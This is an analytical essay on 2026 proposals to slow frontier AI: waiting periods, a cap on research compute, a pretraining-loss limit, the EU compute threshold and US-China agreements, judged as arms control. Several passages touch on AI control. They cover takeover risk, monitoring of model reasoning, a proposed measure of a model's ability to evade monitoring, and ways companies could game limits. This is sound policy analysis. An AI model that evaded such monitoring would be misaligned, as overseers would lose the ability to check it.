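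The first two columns of figures below are Lifland's (2026) estimate of the total delay, from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The last column is Gould and Bostock's (2026) estimate, from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

| Length of wait | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
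|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | No separate estimate | No separate estimate | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | No estimate |

Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time.

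Even these figures may be too high, because Lifland assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. But a company could introduce a series of upgrades, none of which counted as "significantly" more capable than the last.

Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait during which safety and security staff can use a new model, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). The company also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since Anthropic's other research continues. Both may be right, because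 a company can lose customers over a six-week delay that does little to slow the technology.

The 14 days fall well short of what Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) interprets the difference as a sign of pressure from investors, to whom Anthropic had begun selling shares that month. A company that waits alone loses part of its lead over rivals that do not wait.

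Under Amodei's plan, outside evaluators would do the checking, with roughly the same access as employees. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. In its October assessment of Anthropic, METR could publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on evidence that Anthropic had removed. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem of protecting confidential information in arms inspections, which can reveal more than whether a state is cheating. The problem would be worse if the inspectors answered to a rival government.

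### A cap on research computing

Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project propose that, from January 2027, no leading company should use more than 15 per cent of its computing power to make AI more capable. They estimate that this would cause a delay of about a year. They think that is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

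In their example, a company cuts the share of its computing power used for capability research from 64 per cent to about 20 per cent, and raises the share used for serving customers from 19 per cent to 51 per cent. Its research slows, but it can sell more of its existing models, so it may find the cap easier to accept than a halt to all work.

A company would prove its compliance in four steps:

1. It logs every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the time used and the person or account responsible.
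2. Its staff and AI systems sort the jobs into capability research and everything else.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and describes about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capability research.
4. An independent auditor checks the figures.

Larsen and Dean do not think these steps alone would be enough, because a company under pressure could use chips it had left out of its accounts or mislabel its research. They believe that with extra safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if the company tried to deceive them. If that means 6 per cent of all its computing power, a company that reported using 15 per cent might really be using 21 per cent, two-fifths more than the cap allows. They published the proposal containing this estimate quickly, in November, and say they are not very confident in any of its details.

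The distinction between capability research and other work resembles the Biological Weapons Convention's definition by purpose. The distinction would still apply if researchers changed their methods, but the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. Larsen and Dean would count such an experiment as capability research, so doubtful cases would go against the company, much as SALT II's counting rule went against a country that had tested a missile with several warheads.

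A cap set as a share of a company's computing power also loosens as the total grows. If the total grew 2.5-fold a year, 15 per cent of it would equal 64 per cent of the original total after about 19 months. If it grew fourfold a year, this would take about a year. A cap meant to last longer would have to fall over time or limit the amount of computing power as well as the share.

Auditors will find this easier if companies already collect the figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their computing power, how much AI research AI itself does, and how well people oversee AI agents.

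### A common limit on pretraining loss

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI published his proposal to base limits partly on pretraining loss. In pretraining a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and loss measures how bad its predictions are. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 50 per cent, its loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. At 90 per cent, the loss is about 0.11.

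The model's loss on a test text is the average of these numbers, and a lower loss is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, as if the model always had to choose between two equally likely tokens.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most new abilities come from better prediction, so perplexity could serve as a shared measure of progress. In the main passage, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), companies would promise not to pass a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. One possible standard is a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Once companies met the standard, they would set another limit.

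This plan allows for a technology that is still advancing by making each step depend on safety research instead of a date. There may be little time, however. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) falls to between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what they will be. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate from 13 OpenAI models that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, models would cross Pachocki's range in less than seven weeks, compared with 11 months at the old rate.

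OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of its own code. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a concern that the sudden change might be partly an artefact of the measurement, but doubts it. It also notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit on loss adopted in 2023 would have missed most of the progress of those years, which came from later stages of training and from reasoning models.

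Kaplan replied on 4 December and published Anthropic's loss curve. His first objection was that a limit on loss ignores reinforcement learning, and he supported it with scores for OpenAI's models. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported his comparisons in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

| OpenAI models | Pretraining loss | Score for overall capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost equal | 127 and 142.5 |
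| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily get round the limit by making their loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model trained never to write the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would spot that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little more to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

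The third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and, according to 凤凰网, has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 105. If one company splits the passage into 150 tokens, its model's loss is 0.70 per token. If the other splits it into 200, its model's loss is about 0.53, so that model seems much closer to the limit. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Negotiators could solve this by measuring loss per character on a shared text, which Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could prepare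 fairly easily.

Larsen and colleagues are more worried that companies would go on discovering better training methods that a limit on loss kept them from fully using. A company that broke the agreement, or a spy who stole the methods, could then advance very quickly. They also think that today's pretrained models may already be good enough to yield a superhuman AI researcher with further training. They still support a limit on loss as one part of a larger scheme, because it is more concrete than asking each company to argue that its model is safe, and the parties could improve it later. Someone would have to judge disputes, but Pachocki does not say who.

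Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. He suggests combining them with Amodei's waiting period. The added measures would capture progress that loss misses, but they would also give companies more to dispute, since all three are harder to measure than loss.

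The leading company would give up the most under any ceiling, because it would reach the ceiling first. It would also have to disclose more. Pachocki admits that publishing OpenAI's loss gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

### A threshold that a regulator can move

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, already includes a threshold that officials can revise. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model does not belong in the category, and the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold.

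The Commission can change the threshold and add other measures without a new law as algorithms and chips improve. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block a change within three months, and either can extend that period by three more. This process is much quicker than amending a treaty. The ABM Treaty's clause on future systems, by contrast, required both superpowers to agree on each new limit.

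Whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold depends on what the threshold is for. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take only 10^25 in about 15 months. The Commission would then have to lower the threshold tenfold every 15 months to keep covering models of the same ability, and the rules would soon cover many small companies. If it wants to cover only the most advanced models, it might instead have to raise the threshold as companies spend more on training. Under the Act, the Commission must keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, which suggests that the aim is to cover only the most advanced models.

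A compute threshold can also exclude models it is meant to cover. California's 2025 law on frontier models, those at or near the most capable level yet built, set its threshold at 10^26 operations. Kaplan puts many Claude models below that figure, and some of them advanced the frontier, so a model can be among the best in the world and still fall outside the law's definition.

The European threshold does not prevent anyone from building a more capable model, but companies that sell in Europe, wherever they are based, have to spend time and money and give up some secrecy. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the models itself. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover the competition that arms control usually addresses.

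A scheduled review could be useful even where no regulator has such powers. Companies or governments that agreed on a limit for AI could set a date for revising it and keep the old limit in force until they agreed on a new one, which the parties to the 1899 balloon ban did not do.

### The American and Chinese agreements

The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, have made promises about AI that do not limit the models. At a White House summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration prefers to call "super intelligence", and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what either side would have to disclose.

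Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, compares the American and Chinese governments' accounts. The American account describes the dialogue and the channel. The Chinese account says that the two countries can continue talking about AI and jointly prevent its misuse, and that "AI must be kept under human control". Both governments could agree to that because it requires neither to reveal or stop anything.

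*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that before the next summit, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the United States and China expected to exchange good methods for testing advanced models before release. Sharing test methods could help with later limits, since two governments cannot enforce a capability threshold if they measure capability differently.

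Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. The scope of the agreement is unclear from his account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". The second wording would allow a drone to choose its own target in a small engagement.

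The understanding resembles a statement of November 2024, in which Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. It should remain useful as AI advances, because it applies to weak systems as much as strong ones. But outsiders could hardly check compliance, because satellite images and base inspections can't show whether an officer weighed an AI system's recommendation or approved it without reading it. The two countries also give up little. Their leaders have reason to want commanders in charge of major operations anyway, and Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

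Negotiations on autonomous weapons may go further. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to begin drawing up international rules for them. Experts have two years to write a text. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), the conference left open whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Armies already use AI to find and select targets in war, so these talks are starting later in the technology's development than the talks on blinding lasers did, though still before most armies have autonomous weapons in large numbers.

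### Which of these are arms control

Most of these measures either are not agreements between possible enemies or do not limit weapons.

| Measure | Between possible enemies | What it limits | Arms control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period, cap on research computing or limit on loss | No, unless rival governments adopt it | Development of AI for all purposes | Not yet |
| European compute threshold | No | Nothing directly, but it adds duties for companies | No |
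| September dialogue and incident channel | Yes | Nothing | No |
| Shenzhen understanding | Yes | Military use | Yes, but informal and unverified |
| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | Yes | Nothing yet | Only if they produce limits |

Lonergan argues that the September agreement consists of confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstanding each other, rather than arms control. The dialogue and the channel would not restrain either country's AI work or change the balance of power between them, and they include no enforcement or verification.

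Her conclusion is right, but a stronger reason for it than the lack of verification is that the September agreement prohibits nothing. The Biological Weapons Convention and the ban on blinding lasers have no inspections either, but they count as arms control because they prohibit something. By the same test, the Shenzhen understanding counts as a limit on use, although it may be too vague to change what either army does.

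The pacing proposals could become arms control if Washington and Beijing adopted one of them together. Such an agreement would differ from most earlier ones by restricting the development of a civilian technology to prevent dangers that go well beyond war. Vaynman and Volpe found almost no agreements on technologies that are widely used and whose military versions are hard to tell apart from civilian ones. A cap on research computing would face both problems, since the same chips serve customers, train models and support armed forces.

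### Why China might refuse second place

The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it in second place. China was about four months behind on Epoch AI's index in July 2026. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Whether a limit would freeze that gap depends on how the limit is designed.

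Suppose the best American model scores 162 on the index, the best Chinese model scores 157, and both countries improve by 14 points a year. China is then a little over four months behind. If both halved their pace, the gap would still be five points, but China would need almost nine months to cover it. If they agreed instead on a ceiling of 165, the United States would reach it in less than three months and China in about seven, and after that they would be level. A country in second place should therefore prefer a ceiling, and the leader should prefer a limit on speed.

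The American proposals tend to favor the United States, which leads in AI. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports, and he wrote in September that coordinated pacing could give companies time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead. China may see this as a request to slow down and stay behind. The Soviet Union rejected a freeze on missile launchers in 1964, when it was far behind, and accepted one after it had caught up.

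Arms control does not always require parity. In 1922 Japan accepted a battleship fleet 60 per cent the size of America's in exchange for limits on American bases in the Pacific. The United States might similarly offer China access to better chips in return for checks on how Chinese companies use them. But the Commerce Department further tightened the chip restrictions in the week of the Shenzhen summit. Bessent said afterwards that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead.

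Trump has been no more willing to give up the lead. Lonergan quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Straits Times reported that when he agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A leader who thinks his country is likely to win can be expected to respond this way whatever stage the technology has reached.

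Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about what to do while the governments are so far apart. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Amodei's answer to worries about China, which is that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

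Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and to show Beijing that it is serious. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

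A pause would test whether China wants a deal, but China might also use it to catch up. Lifland's case depends on the United States being able to tell early enough whether China wanted a deal or was catching up. An audit like the one Larsen and Dean propose might show this, but only if China let foreign auditors into its data centres.

Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders were friendly in Shenzhen but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
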